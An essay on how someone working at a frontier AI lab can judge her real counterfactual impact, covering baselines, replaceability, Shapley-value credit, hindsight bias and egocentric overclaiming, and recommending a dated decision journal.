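# Keeping a record of one's actual counterfactual impact inside an AI lab

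## What it means to make a difference at an AI lab

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under a named alternative. Charities and policy researchers use it to work out what a donation or programme changed, and it can also be applied to a job. It matters especially to people who work at frontier AI labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) while believing that the technology may do enormous harm. For example, in a post about his move from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, Joe Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at ten per cent or more. He still took the job, to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. Someone in that position can write down, with dates, what she expects her presence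 to change, and check later what did change. This record is of little use unless she is clear about what would count as a change.

Such an employee most readily turns to the replaceability claim, which is that if she declined the work, someone else would do it about as well and as soon. Labs have far more applicants than posts. She reasons that if she turned down the offer or quit, another engineer would have her job within weeks and write much the same code, so the world would be in the same danger. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports hearing this claim from people weighing up jobs at AI companies. Whole companies reason the same way. According to NDTV's article *AI Could Kill All Humans* (September 2026), the labs race because each thinks a rival would get there anyway if it slowed down.

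She may also believe that she does more good inside the lab than outside it, because she sits in the meetings, her colleagues trust her, and she can object when a risky launch comes up. This is the influence-from-within claim, which holds that an employee's presence will move the lab's decisions in a safer direction. Carlsmith gives a version of it when he lists good things that AI companies are unusually well placed to do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. 80,000 Hours is less enthusiastic, treating influence over a lab's culture or decisions as a bonus for someone who has other reasons to work there.

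Both claims are partly moral. Whether it is acceptable to do harmful work because someone else would otherwise do it is an ethical question, and 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for refusing even then. But both claims are also partly factual. They depend on whether a comparable engineer would have filled her post and whether the launch would have gone ahead without her objection. If the next hire would do everything she does, as well and as soon, he would also raise the same objections, and hers would make no difference. She can therefore hold both claims only if the next hire would match her engineering but not her influence on decisions.

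### A subtraction with one number missing

The definition fits on a line:

impact = Y(with me) − Y(without me)

Y is whatever outcome she chooses to measure over a stated period, such as the number of serious faults a team catches in a year, the date on which a lab adopts a rule, or the probability of a catastrophe. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), Paul Holland, building on work by Donald Rubin, wrote the effect of a treatment t on a single unit u as Yt(u) − Yc(u), where c is the control, meaning what would have happened to the unit instead of the treatment. Here the unit is one lab in one year, t is "she works there" and c is "she doesn't".

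Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference is that nobody can observe both Yt(u) and Yc(u), the outcomes with the treatment and with the control, on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. A child who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Holland points out that when people feel they know both values for a light switch, because they can flick it on and off, they are relying on assumptions about how steady the wiring is. If the light had been flickering all evening, one flick would prove very little. A lab is much less steady, since its models, managers and competitors change from month to month, and nobody can rerun 2026 with a different person in the same job.

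So whenever an employee makes a claim about her own impact, she is comparing a number she could in principle look up with one she has to assume. Holland thought causal knowledge was still possible. Scientists get around the problem by assuming that a unit stays the same over time or by averaging over many units, and people can also estimate the missing number in a single case. But he warned that all these methods rely on assumptions that usually can't be tested.

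He also preferred to study the effects of causes rather than the causes of effects, but both questions come up at work. An employee with a job offer wants to know what will happen if she accepts, while one looking back on a cancelled launch wants to know whether she was the reason it was cancelled. The subtraction above suits making a decision. It is much more awkward for assigning responsibility for past events, as the case of several people acting together will show.

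### Three baselines for one engineer

Holland writes that the effect of a cause "is always relative to another cause", so an employee measuring her impact has to say which alternative she means by "without me". The alternative she picks is called the baseline.

A hypothetical engineer works on the team that monitors a lab's AI agents for dangerous behaviour. Y is the number of serious faults that anyone catches in a year before the agents reach customers. With her in the job, Y is ten. All the figures below are made up, and only the last column matters.

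| Baseline | With her | Without her | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next-best candidate has the post | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| The post stays empty and colleagues cover part of it | 10 | 3 | +7 |
| She works for an outside evaluator and the next-best candidate has the post | 10 | 12 | −2 |

The 12 in the bottom row is the eight faults her successor catches plus four that she catches from outside and that nobody inside would have noticed. On these numbers, the same engineer doing the same work equally well can make a small, large, or negative difference.

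No row is the right comparison in every case. The next-best candidate is the one to use for testing the replaceability claim, and 80,000 Hours gives a reason to expect a gap there. Hiring rounds are imperfect, but an offer is still some evidence that she would do the work better than the next person on the list. (If the work is harmful, doing it better is worse.) The empty post is a more realistic comparison if the lab is short of people. 80,000 Hours thinks high salaries and fast hiring suggest that it is, in which case one more capable person partly adds to the work done rather than only displacing a rival. 80,000 Hours also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to weigh much in the decision. That is fair, but the difficulty of modelling it leaves open whether the true figure is large or small.

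The bottom row is the relevant one for deciding whether to take the job or stay in it, because only that row includes what she would otherwise do with her year. It also depends on whether the lab would replace her. If it didn't, the lab would catch three faults without her and she would catch four from outside, so staying would mean three more faults caught in total, whereas with a successor it meant two fewer. A full tally would also include what the next-best candidate would do if he weren't hired.

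People face this choice in practice. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton announced that he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Carlsmith, who moved to Anthropic, says that much of his uncertainty about joining concerned whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

The right baseline for judging an employee's impact is the same lab without her. In Holland's framework, something counts as an alternative only if the unit could really have been exposed to it, and one engineer's resignation would leave the rest of the staff in place. An employee who instead pictures a lab where nobody cares about safety may overestimate how much her presence matters.

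### Effort, output, credit and being consulted

Effort and output can both feel like impact to the person doing the work. Effort is easier to discount, since a person can work eighty-hour weeks on a safeguard that management then drops. Output is real, which makes it easier to mistake for impact. The engineer in the invented example did catch ten faults, and her annual review will list all ten, but her successor would have caught eight of them.

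Derek Parfit gives a starker version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a work of moral philosophy. A woman can save either one man's life or another man's arm. She knows that if she doesn't save the life, someone else will, but nobody else can save the arm. In ordinary speech, we would say she gives the greater benefit by saving the life. Parfit says she should save the arm, because the first man will live whatever she does, and her choice only affects whether the second man keeps his arm.

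Other people assign credit, and they give more of it to visible work. The person who presents the test results gets more credit than the person who talked a manager out of a bad idea over lunch, though the second may have changed more. Being consulted is the most flattering form of credit, but it doesn't always mean having influence. Suppose a vice-president asks an engineer whether a launch should go ahead, she advises a delay, and the launch is delayed. She influenced the decision only if the launch would otherwise have kept its date, and the vice-president may have made up his mind the day before and wanted someone to agree with him. Her record also needs to specify whether the baseline is what would have happened if she had said yes or if nobody had asked her, because only the second bears on whether her presence at the lab matters.

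### Sooner, larger, better

Many changes that one person brings about would have happened without them, only later. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, so without either man, much the same mathematics would probably have arrived some years later. Changes inside a lab are often like this, because when one employee argues for a rule, others tend to argue for it within a few months.

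Bringing a change forward still has an effect, which should be measured by the time gained. Suppose the engineer persuades the lab to install an automatic shut-off for agents that misbehave, but the lab would have installed it six weeks later anyway. If the shut-off prevents two incidents a year, her impact is 2 × 6/52, or about a quarter of an incident. If the lab would never have installed it without her and had kept running such agents for three years, her impact would be six incidents, even though the meeting, the argument and the resulting rule would look the same.

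The same arithmetic applies to harm. 80,000 Hours judges that most roles at these companies speed up progress towards very powerful AI, which leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. An engineer who brings a model forward by six weeks removes six weeks of that time, even if the model was coming regardless. People who argue that someone else would have done the work usually overlook that the other person might have done it later.

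An effect has a size, meaning how much changed, and a sign, meaning whether the change was for the better. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. 80,000 Hours notes that it has helped developers control their models and has also, arguably, sped up the whole field. Hardly anyone doubts that its effect was large, but people still dispute whether it was good. Even a delay in AI development has an uncertain sign, because computing power keeps accumulating while developers wait, and development might then be faster and more dangerous when it resumes.

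Suppose an employee's work has a 60 per cent chance of doing ten units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing ten units of harm. Its expected value is +2. If the chance of good is 45 per cent instead, the expected value is −1. She could spend a year collecting proof that her work changed the lab's direction, measure the size of the effect exactly, and still not know whether its expected value is positive or negative. Carlsmith writes of the "sign-uncertainty" that afflicts most action in AI. He feels worse when he pictures the AI landscape without Anthropic than with it, but he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does net good. He treats whether his own work there does good as a separate question, which requires a comparison with a different baseline.

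The replaceability claim is only about the size of an employee's impact. If it is true, the employee makes less difference, for good as well as for harm. The influence-from-within claim requires that the employee has an impact and that the impact is good, so it takes more evidence to support.

### Eight signatures where five would do

Employees often respond to danger jointly, and subtracting one person's contribution then gives strange answers. Suppose the head of a lab has privately decided to postpone a launch if at least five of his team leads sign a letter against it. Eight sign, and he postpones. If any one of them had not signed, the other seven signatures would still have been enough. Each signer's but-for effect, the difference that her signature alone made, is therefore zero, even though the eight signatures together caused the postponement.

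This is overdetermination, in which several causes are together more than enough to produce an effect, so removing any one changes nothing. Parfit's example is two people who shoot a third at the same moment, either shot being fatal. Neither made the victim's death any more certain, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit therefore looks at sets of acts as well as single ones. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set that together harms people, or be what someone ought to do because it belongs to a set that together helps them. In the letter's case, four of the eight would have had to withdraw together to save the launch date.

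If exactly five people sign, the letter fails without any one of them, so each signer can claim the entire postponement, and the five claims add up to five postponements. A sixth signature would remove all five claims, even though the outcome would be the same. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post defending the with-and-without comparison, accepts this result because the differences that several people make need not add up to the total. If two judges on a panel of three vote for a debater, each of those judges is responsible for the win, and so is the debater.

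Others want shares that do add up, and use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory named after its inventor, Lloyd Shapley. Each participant's share is what they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. If a postponement takes five signatures, the fifth person to sign adds all of it and the others add nothing. When eight people sign, each comes fifth in one-eighth of the orders, so each gets one-eighth of the postponement. When five sign, each gets one-fifth.

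Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the fullest case for using Shapley values. The shares add up to the total, people in identical positions get identical shares, the order in which people arrived doesn't matter, and a person whose presence never changes anything gets nothing. Sempere's GPT-2 example shows why this might matter at an AI lab. Ten people each replicate and release that early language model, and any one release is enough to cause the full ten million units of damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it regardless, so each has a but-for effect of zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them one million units. The replaceability claim works the same way with more people. If everyone in a field relies on it, everyone is right about their own effect and the harm still happens.

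Sempere also applies the method to hiring. One employer has a post worth 100 units and several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. Any one applicant's but-for effect is nil. With three applicants the employer's share is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33. (For seven applicants Sempere prints 85.71 and 2.38, which are the values for six. The correct ones are 87.5 and 1.79.)

The objection is that someone's share of the credit for a past result is a poor guide to what they should do next. Parfit had attacked a simpler relative of the Shapley value, which divides the total equally among those who took part. In one of his cases, it takes four rescuers to save a hundred people, but one of the four could instead go off alone and save fifty others. An equal share of the joint rescue is twenty-five lives, so a rescuer who compares shares goes off alone, and fifty more people die than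 had to. The same problem arises with the letter. Four colleagues have signed and won't withdraw. The engineer could add the fifth name, or spend the evening on something that would achieve 0.3 of a postponement. Her Shapley share of the letter would be only 0.2, but she should obviously sign, because her signature would secure a whole postponement.

A defender of the Shapley value can answer that the four signatures are now fixed, so only one person is still deciding, and that for a single participant the Shapley value equals the ordinary difference, as Sempere notes. That is correct, but the defender is then relying on the ordinary difference to get the answer.

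Sempere's best argument concerns people who are all still deciding. Two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. If each expects the other to back the joint project, each sees a difference of 15 from joining, so both join and together they get 15 instead of 20. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* replies, about a similar case, that each donor has to work out what the other would really do. If one donor's withdrawal would lead the other to switch as well, withdrawing yields 20 and the with-and-without comparison recommends it. If the other donor would stay regardless, joining him is the right decision. This seems correct, though two donors who never talk to each other may still end up with 15.

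*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value indisputably correct where people cooperate, while the 2026 blog post treats the opposite view as settled. A reader's comment under that post is probably right that dividing credit fairly and choosing what to do are separate problems.

Before the letter goes round, the engineer doesn't know how many people will sign, but she can estimate the chance that her name will decide the outcome. Suppose the letter needs five signatures and nine colleagues might sign besides her. Her signature is decisive only if exactly four of them sign. If each is as likely to sign as not, independently of the others, that chance is 126 in 512, about 25 per cent. If each is 90 per cent likely to sign, it is under one in a thousand. If she has no idea how willing they are, and treats every level of willingness from 0 to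 100 per cent as equally plausible, the chance averages exactly one in ten. That is also her Shapley value, or fair share of the credit, among ten possible signers. Once she learns something about her colleagues, the forecast and the fair share differ, and she should act on the forecast.

The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. If we include the head of the lab, without whom no letter works, he gets four ninths of the credit, and each of the eight signers' shares drops from 12.5 per cent to about 7 per cent. Sempere found the same effect in a vaccination example, where a charity's share fell from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he counted the government as ten necessary bodies instead of one.

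Real cases don't come with a list of participants. NDTV reports that hundreds of AI employees signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown. According to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), staff at several labs were meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners by September, and some were urging their executives to pause. Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. An engineer who had signed the letter and spoken at one of the dinners might want to record that staff had influenced the executives. Her own but-for effect was almost certainly zero. Any share of the credit she calculated would depend on whether she counted Jacob Coxon, whose public resignation from Anthropic that week had set off much of the discussion, and the executives, who had been writing about the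 dangers for years. The outcome she could point to by then was a set of statements. Whether any lab would train its next model more slowly was a separate outcome, and nobody knew it yet.

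## How memory changes past forecasts and inflates credit

To test either claim, an employee has to compare what happened with what she expected when she took the job. She may have expected that the lab could replace her within a month with someone about as good. She may have thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the lab would start publishing its safety tests if she was there to argue for it. If she kept no notes, a year later she has to recall these expectations when she already knows how things turned out.

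Once people know an outcome, they tend to think they expected it more than they did, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An employee with this bias will remember her forecasts as roughly right whatever the lab did, because she has shifted them towards the result without noticing. She also needs an honest account of her own part in events, which people tend to overstate.

### Nixon's two trips

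Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well students at two Israeli universities remembered their own forecasts. Before Richard Nixon's trip to China in February 1972 or to the Soviet Union that May, the students read a list of fifteen things that might happen on the trip and gave each a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. The possible events included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme.

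Nobody told the students that they would see the list again. Some time after the trip, the researchers gave them the same fifteen outcomes in a different order and asked them to recall the probabilities they had given. Students who couldn't remember a figure were asked to write what they would have said on the eve of the visit. Finally, the students reported which outcomes they believed had happened, so that the researchers could compare these beliefs with the probabilities they remembered.

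About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had actually given to events they believed had happened. The share was 84 per cent among those who waited three to six months and 67 per cent among those who waited two weeks. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the longer wait is closer to an employee's situation.

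Those percentages count people, and don't show how far each memory moved. For that, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the median answers. For events that students believed had happened, it was:

recalled probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

When people believed an event had happened, they remembered a forecast of 20 per cent as about 61 per cent, and a forecast of 50 per cent as about 73. Ordinary forgetting would produce some of this, since people who vaguely remember a low number often guess a middling one. But across all events, whether or not they had happened, people remembered a forecast of 20 per cent as only about 27. Most of the jump to 61 therefore came from believing that the event had happened.

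The effect was weak for events that students believed had not happened. 57 per cent generally remembered giving those a lower probability than they had, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In the class that forecast both trips in February and recalled its answers in June, about 60 per cent generally remembered giving higher probabilities even to things that hadn't happened. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people pay less attention to things that don't happen, or that the students remembered being surprised at how little the trips had achieved. An employee can't correct her remembered forecasts by lowering them all by a standard amount, because the error depends on how each one turned out.

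By the students' own account, a tenth of the events they had originally given no chance took place, as did 16 per cent of those they had put at 5 per cent. Yet they remembered putting very few of the events that happened below 30 per cent. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone who puts an event at 30 per cent and, after it happens, remembers having said 50. He concludes that he more or less expected it and should be better prepared next time for anything he puts at 50 per cent, so he is surprised again when the next event he puts at 30 per cent happens.

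Having made a forecast didn't seem to reduce the students' bias. The researchers also asked students who had never made a forecast what they would have predicted before the trip, and compared their answers with the median forecasts that others had actually made. These students were about as biased as the first group. This comparison is rougher than the main one, but it suggests that an employee gains little from making a forecast unless she can look it up later.

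### How well the finding has held up

Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 scholarly papers that feature hindsight bias, in fields from labour disputes to medical diagnosis. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. According to *Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007), warning people about the bias has had limited success, and researchers usually need a great deal of effort to reduce it much.

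Recent replications have had mixed results. In a 1975 experiment, Fischhoff told people how a historical episode had ended and asked how likely that ending had been. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the experiment's entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists three attempts to replicate it. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but two lower-profile attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. These experiments test a related error, because the participants had made no forecasts of their own to remember. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task. They remembered their confidence as closer to their later performance than it had been. The shift was 0.36 standard deviations, and training did not reliably reduce it.

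Feeling sure of a memory does not protect against hindsight bias. In Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler's *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), 90 people judged the probabilities of two possible outcomes in short scenarios, sometimes with the true outcome shown and an instruction to ignore it. Two weeks later, 64 of them judged the scenarios again, along with some new ones. They rated the true outcome about 11 points higher in scenarios they merely recognised than in new ones, and about 25 points higher in scenarios where they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly.

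In the same experiment, when the researchers removed the outcome from the page and immediately asked again, the average estimate fell from 59 per cent to 49, about the same as for people who had never learned the outcome. So people can sometimes recover how things looked beforehand. Two weeks later, participants mostly stuck to whichever answer they had given last. Those who had last answered with the outcome in front of them averaged 63 per cent, and those who had last answered without it averaged 54. If the same is true at work, an employee who explains a cancelled launch to colleagues who know it was cancelled may come to remember that explanation as her original view.

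The amount an employee has to remember may also affect how well she recalls her forecasts. In *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, Kaida and Kaida (2023) asked 63 people numerical questions, taught them the correct answers, and tested their memory of their original answers a few hours later. People who had to learn 50 correct answers misremembered their original ones more than people who had to learn 20. Kaida and Kaida present this as pilot data, but an employee who spends a year learning test results and launch decisions has far more than 50 outcomes to keep separate from her guesses.

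Someone who says "I knew it all along" may have misremembered her forecast, come to think that the outcome was bound to happen, or come to think that she could have foreseen it. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, measured all three in 91 people, about half in their late teens or twenties and the rest aged 64 or over. They imagined themselves in sixteen everyday situations, said how they expected each to turn out, and then heard the ending. Their recalled expectations moved 7.2 points towards the ending on a 100-point scale, and the shift was larger among the older adults. But after hearing the endings, they rated them 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before.

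An employee can therefore sincerely say that nobody saw a decision coming and still misremember her own forecast of it. If the decision comes to seem inevitable, that also changes her baseline, because she will think the lab would have made it without her. She may then give herself no credit for a change she did bring about. Groß and Bayen think their participants found the endings less inevitable partly because nobody explained them, since earlier experiments had found that outcomes seem more inevitable when a good explanation is available. Staff at a lab usually hear plenty of explanations after a big decision.

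### Jellybeans, ice cream and the next forecast

Fischhoff and Beyth speculated that people who misremember their forecasts fail to learn from them. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) tested this idea in the last two of the five studies in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* All five concern predictions about feelings, which people get wrong in consistent ways. For instance, people expect a defeat to upset them for longer than it does, and they still expect this after many defeats.

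The first three studies established the memory error. Nineteen Philadelphia Eagles supporters predicted how happy they would be five days after a Super Bowl defeat. On a seven-point scale, they predicted 3.95, later reported 4.89, and remembered having predicted 4.47. Seventy-three John McCain supporters made the same error when recalling how they had expected to feel if Barack Obama won the 2008 election. In the third study, students tried to remember how happy they had expected to be if Obama became the Democratic nominee. Those listening to a sombre piece by Mahler remembered expecting less happiness than those listening to cheerful Mozart. People seem to infer their past predictions from how they feel now.

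In Study 4, forty students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted how happy they would be at the end of the term with and without it. They expected the purchase to make a large difference. Two months later, students who had bought the item were no happier than those who hadn't, and both groups remembered their predictions as less extreme than they had been. The researchers had also asked at both points how much a major purchase affects happiness in general. Students' ratings of this effect fell over the term, but mostly among those who remembered their predictions fairly accurately. Ratings fell by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale among students with small recall errors, and by 0.27 among those with large errors, which was too little to distinguish from no change.

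Study 4 found only a correlation between poor recall and poor learning, and it narrowly missed conventional significance (p = .055). In Study 5, the researchers controlled what people could see. Fifty-three students predicted how much they would enjoy a middling jellybean after eating their favourite flavour and after eating their least favourite. On average, they expected the first flavour to change their enjoyment by about 34 points. When they ate the jellybeans a month later, the first flavour changed their enjoyment by about 9 points. They then made a similar prediction about ice cream.

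Before making the new prediction, about ice cream, 22 of the students found their old jellybean answer sheet on top of their papers. The experimenters said it was there to keep their materials together and didn't ask about it. The other 31 students didn't see theirs. Students who saw their old forecasts cut the expected effect of order by 31.8 points between the jellybean prediction and the ice cream one, while those who didn't cut it by 11.9. The second group later remembered predicting an effect of about 12 points, but they had written about 30. Since 12 was close to what they had experienced, their remembered predictions didn't look wrong to them.

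This is the most direct evidence for keeping a record, because the researchers varied whether people could see their real forecast and then measured what they predicted next. The other studies show that memory is unreliable, which is a good reason to want a record but doesn't prove that one would help. Meyvis and colleagues suggest that people might learn more if they kept an easily accessible record of their forecasts.

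The jellybean study is limited evidence about forecasts of a lab's launch policy. The groups were small, and the students were forecasting their own feelings, which they could check by eating a jellybean. An employee who forecasts her lab's decision may wait a year for the result and then disagree with colleagues about what it was. The students also made their second forecast minutes after the reminder, so the study can't show whether the lesson lasted. That forecast, about ice cream, moved closer to their experience with jellybeans, but they never tasted the ice cream, so nobody checked whether it was accurate.

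Other research leaves the link between memory and learning fairly open. Blank and colleagues remarked in 2007 that surprisingly few studies had looked at it directly. Researchers have long assumed that hindsight bias makes people more confident in later decisions, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no earlier empirical evidence of this. Some psychologists regard the bias as a side effect of learning. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, set out to replicate an experiment in which people who learned some true facts misremembered their own earlier estimates and also made better estimates about new things.

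Someone working at a lab could easily get better at forecasting while misremembering her old forecasts. After a year she probably understands how the lab makes decisions much better than she did on her first day. But she took the job because of what she believed before she started. If she remembers those beliefs as closer to what she knows now, she can't tell whether her reasons for joining were any good.

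### Whose work was it?

Even with an accurate forecast, she still has to work out how much of the result was due to her. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples to judge, separately, how far each spouse was responsible for twenty household activities. In most couples, the spouses' estimates of their own shares added up to more than 100%. This was also true of undesirable activities, such as causing arguments.

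Ross and Sicoly argue that people claim too much credit because they remember their own contributions more easily. Spouses could give more examples of what they had done themselves than of what their partner had done, and those with the most lopsided memories tended to claim the most credit. When asked for the turning point of a recent game, basketball players mostly named something their own team had done. Graduates gave their thesis supervisors a larger share of the credit when asked how much the supervisor had contributed than when asked how much they had contributed themselves.

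Academic co-authors make the same mistake. Eugene Caruso, Nicholas Epley and Max Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, found that the shares people claim in joint work add up to more than 100%, and that the excess shrinks when they first think about what each other member did. But members who had done a lot of the work then became less satisfied and less keen to collaborate again. In a 2016 paper, Juliana Schroeder, Caruso and Epley found that overclaiming grows with the number of authors on an article and the number of business students in a study group. Larger groups have more work by other people to overlook, and a safety evaluation at a frontier lab can involve dozens of people.

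The shares that couples and co-authors claim should add up to the whole, unlike the but-for claims of the five people who signed the letter, because couples and co-authors are dividing up work already done. So these studies show that people overestimate how much of the work they did, which is different from overestimating their impact. But an employee who thinks she did half the work on a safeguard, when she did a fifth, will probably also overestimate how much of it would have been missing without her.

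If people overclaim only because their own actions come to mind more easily than other people's, they would overclaim harm as well as good, as the couples did with arguments. An engineer would then overstate her part in speeding up a dangerous model as well as her part in making it safer. This would make the replaceability claim look weaker to her than it should, while the influence-from-within claim would look stronger. But people also have a motive to remember the good they did more readily than the harm. If that motive affects memory, both claims will look stronger to her than they should.

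There is some evidence that memory changes past forecasts and inflates credit. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* (Li, Guo and Hwang, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which business students showed hindsight bias about their own successes and their competitors' failures, but not about their own failures or their competitors' successes. Li and colleagues then studied 84 players from two Korean university football teams. An hour before the teams played each other, every player predicted that his own side would win and said how confident he was. Four days later, the winners remembered being slightly more confident than they had been, and the losers slightly less. The shifts were tiny, about one point out of 100 for the winners and about three for the losing players who had been on the pitch. The losers' shift also fits ordinary hindsight bias, since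 they had learned that their team lost.

Experiments with money provide stronger evidence of a motive. In *Motivated Misremembering of Selfish Decisions* (2020), Ryan Carlson and colleagues had people divide money between themselves and someone else, then recall how much they had given. Across five experiments with 3,190 participants, people tended to remember giving more than they had, even when accurate recall earned them a bonus. The error occurred mainly among those who had given less than they themselves thought fair, and it disappeared when they didn't feel responsible for the unfair split. Simple forgetting wouldn't explain this pattern.

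Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino argued in 2016 that memories of one's own unethical acts become less clear over time than other memories do. In 2018, Matthew Stanley, Brenda Yang and Felipe De Brigard tried to reproduce the effect for wrongdoing that participants had only imagined, and found no sign of it. Carlson's participants had really kept the money, so that failure doesn't count directly against his result. It is still a reason to be less confident that guilt distorts memory than that outcomes do.

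Of the people in these experiments, Carlson's selfish givers are the most like someone who works at a lab she considers dangerous, though she has far more at stake. Suppose she tells herself on joining that she will resign if the lab ever launches a model without finishing its safety tests. Eight months later it does, and she stays because her bonus is due and her team needs her. If she is like the people who gave less than they thought fair, she may come to remember a looser promise, perhaps that she would resign if the lab did this repeatedly. Unless she wrote the original promise down, she has no way to find out that she broke it.

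## What to write down, and when

An employee who writes down her expectations when she takes the job can look them up a year later instead of relying on memory. The usual format is the decision journal, a dated record of a decision, the reasons for it and its expected results, which she writes before she knows the outcome. Writers on management and investing have long recommended keeping one. An employee who wants to test her own influence also has to record what she expects the lab to do both with her and without her.

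### Drucker, Kahneman and a template

In *Managing Oneself* (2005), the management writer Peter Drucker called the practice feedback analysis. He advised writing down what you expect to happen whenever you make a key decision, then comparing it with the results nine or 12 months later. He used the method to find out what he was good at, and was surprised to learn that he understood technical people intuitively. He credited the method to a fourteenth-century German theologian, whom he didn't name, and thought it explained the success of John Calvin and Ignatius of Loyola, who he said taught it to their followers. He gave no source for this history. His evidence that the method works was his own experience, which lasted 15 to 20 years by this account and 50 by another reproduced in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*.

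The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave investors similar advice, though only a second-hand version is on record. In *Michael Mauboussin*, a page on the decision-making website Farnam Street, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin recalls asking Kahneman for the one thing an investor could do to improve. Kahneman told him to buy a very cheap notebook and write down, for each consequential decision, what he expected to happen and why. Mauboussin adds that a stock sometimes rises for reasons very different from the ones its buyer expected, and that only a written record will show this.

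The template in Farnam Street's *Decision Journal* has eight items: the situation, the problem, the variables, the complications, the alternatives rejected, the range of outcomes, the expected outcomes with a probability for each, and the time of day and how the writer feels. An employee could fill in all eight about a job at a lab and still be unable to test her influence. The template includes no date for checking the result and no rule for deciding whether a forecast came true, and the probabilities all describe what happens if she goes ahead.

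### How far anyone has tested it

Researchers have tested parts of this practice, but rarely the whole. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Walters and Fernbach, 2021), investors recalled their most important recent trades and then looked up the returns. They remembered higher returns than they had earned, and those with larger errors tended to be more overconfident and to trade more often. In another experiment, people who looked up their past trades were less overconfident and traded less than people who reported them from memory. Consulting a record changed what people did next, as it did for the students who saw their old jellybean forecasts. But the investors looked up returns and had no written forecasts to check.

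Cipriano, Jiao and Gruca (2020), in *Can Investing Diaries Be Hazardous to Your Financial Health?*, come closest to testing a written forecast diary. They worried about the "explanation effect" found in earlier experiments, in which people who explained why something would happen came to think it more likely and held on to that belief when contrary evidence arrived. They used four prediction markets from 1999 to 2002, in which people traded real money on how much a film would earn in its first four weeks. Before trading opened, graduate business students forecast the earnings and justified their forecasts in two to four pages as coursework. Other traders wrote nothing.

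On the night before each film opened, the students tended to hold more of whichever security matched their own forecast than other traders did. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of 21 groups. (They write 16 in the text, but their table and their percentage both give 15.) Cipriano and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence. It is weak evidence that writing caused the overconfidence, since anyone who expects a film to earn a certain amount will tend to buy the matching security, with or without a diary. The writers also didn't lose much money by it. Those whose forecasts were wrong got back 74 cents on the dollar on average, against 71 for the traders who wrote nothing, and they did clearly worse in only one market. Nobody in the study went back to a diary before making a later decision, so the study could detect harm from writing but not the main benefit. As evidence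 of that benefit, Cipriano and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Davies, in which giving people the notes from their original judgement nearly eliminated hindsight bias.

Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle (2024), in *Decision Advisor*, randomly assigned people with a real decision to make either to state their preferred option or to work through a program that had them list options and estimate the probability of each consequence. Up to six months later, 194 people reported back. Those who had used the program regretted their decisions more and were more likely to say they had put the decision off for too long, although the program had made them more confident at the time. Clearer Thinking, the group that built the tool, accepted that the original version was unhelpful and tried to improve it. The trial suggests that careful writing can feel more useful than it is, though regret is a poor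 measure of whether a decision was right, and someone who has examined a choice closely may just find more in it to regret.

None of these researchers followed people who kept a journal for a year, reviewed it and then forecast again. The main reasons to keep one at a lab are that memory is unreliable and a journal takes little effort.

### The entry on joining

The journal should include an entry on joining, a set of forecasts of one's influence, and a running log of attempts to change decisions. For example, a researcher might have an offer from a frontier lab's evaluation team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. She thinks the lab's work is dangerous, and she expects to get the lab to make launch conditional on a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

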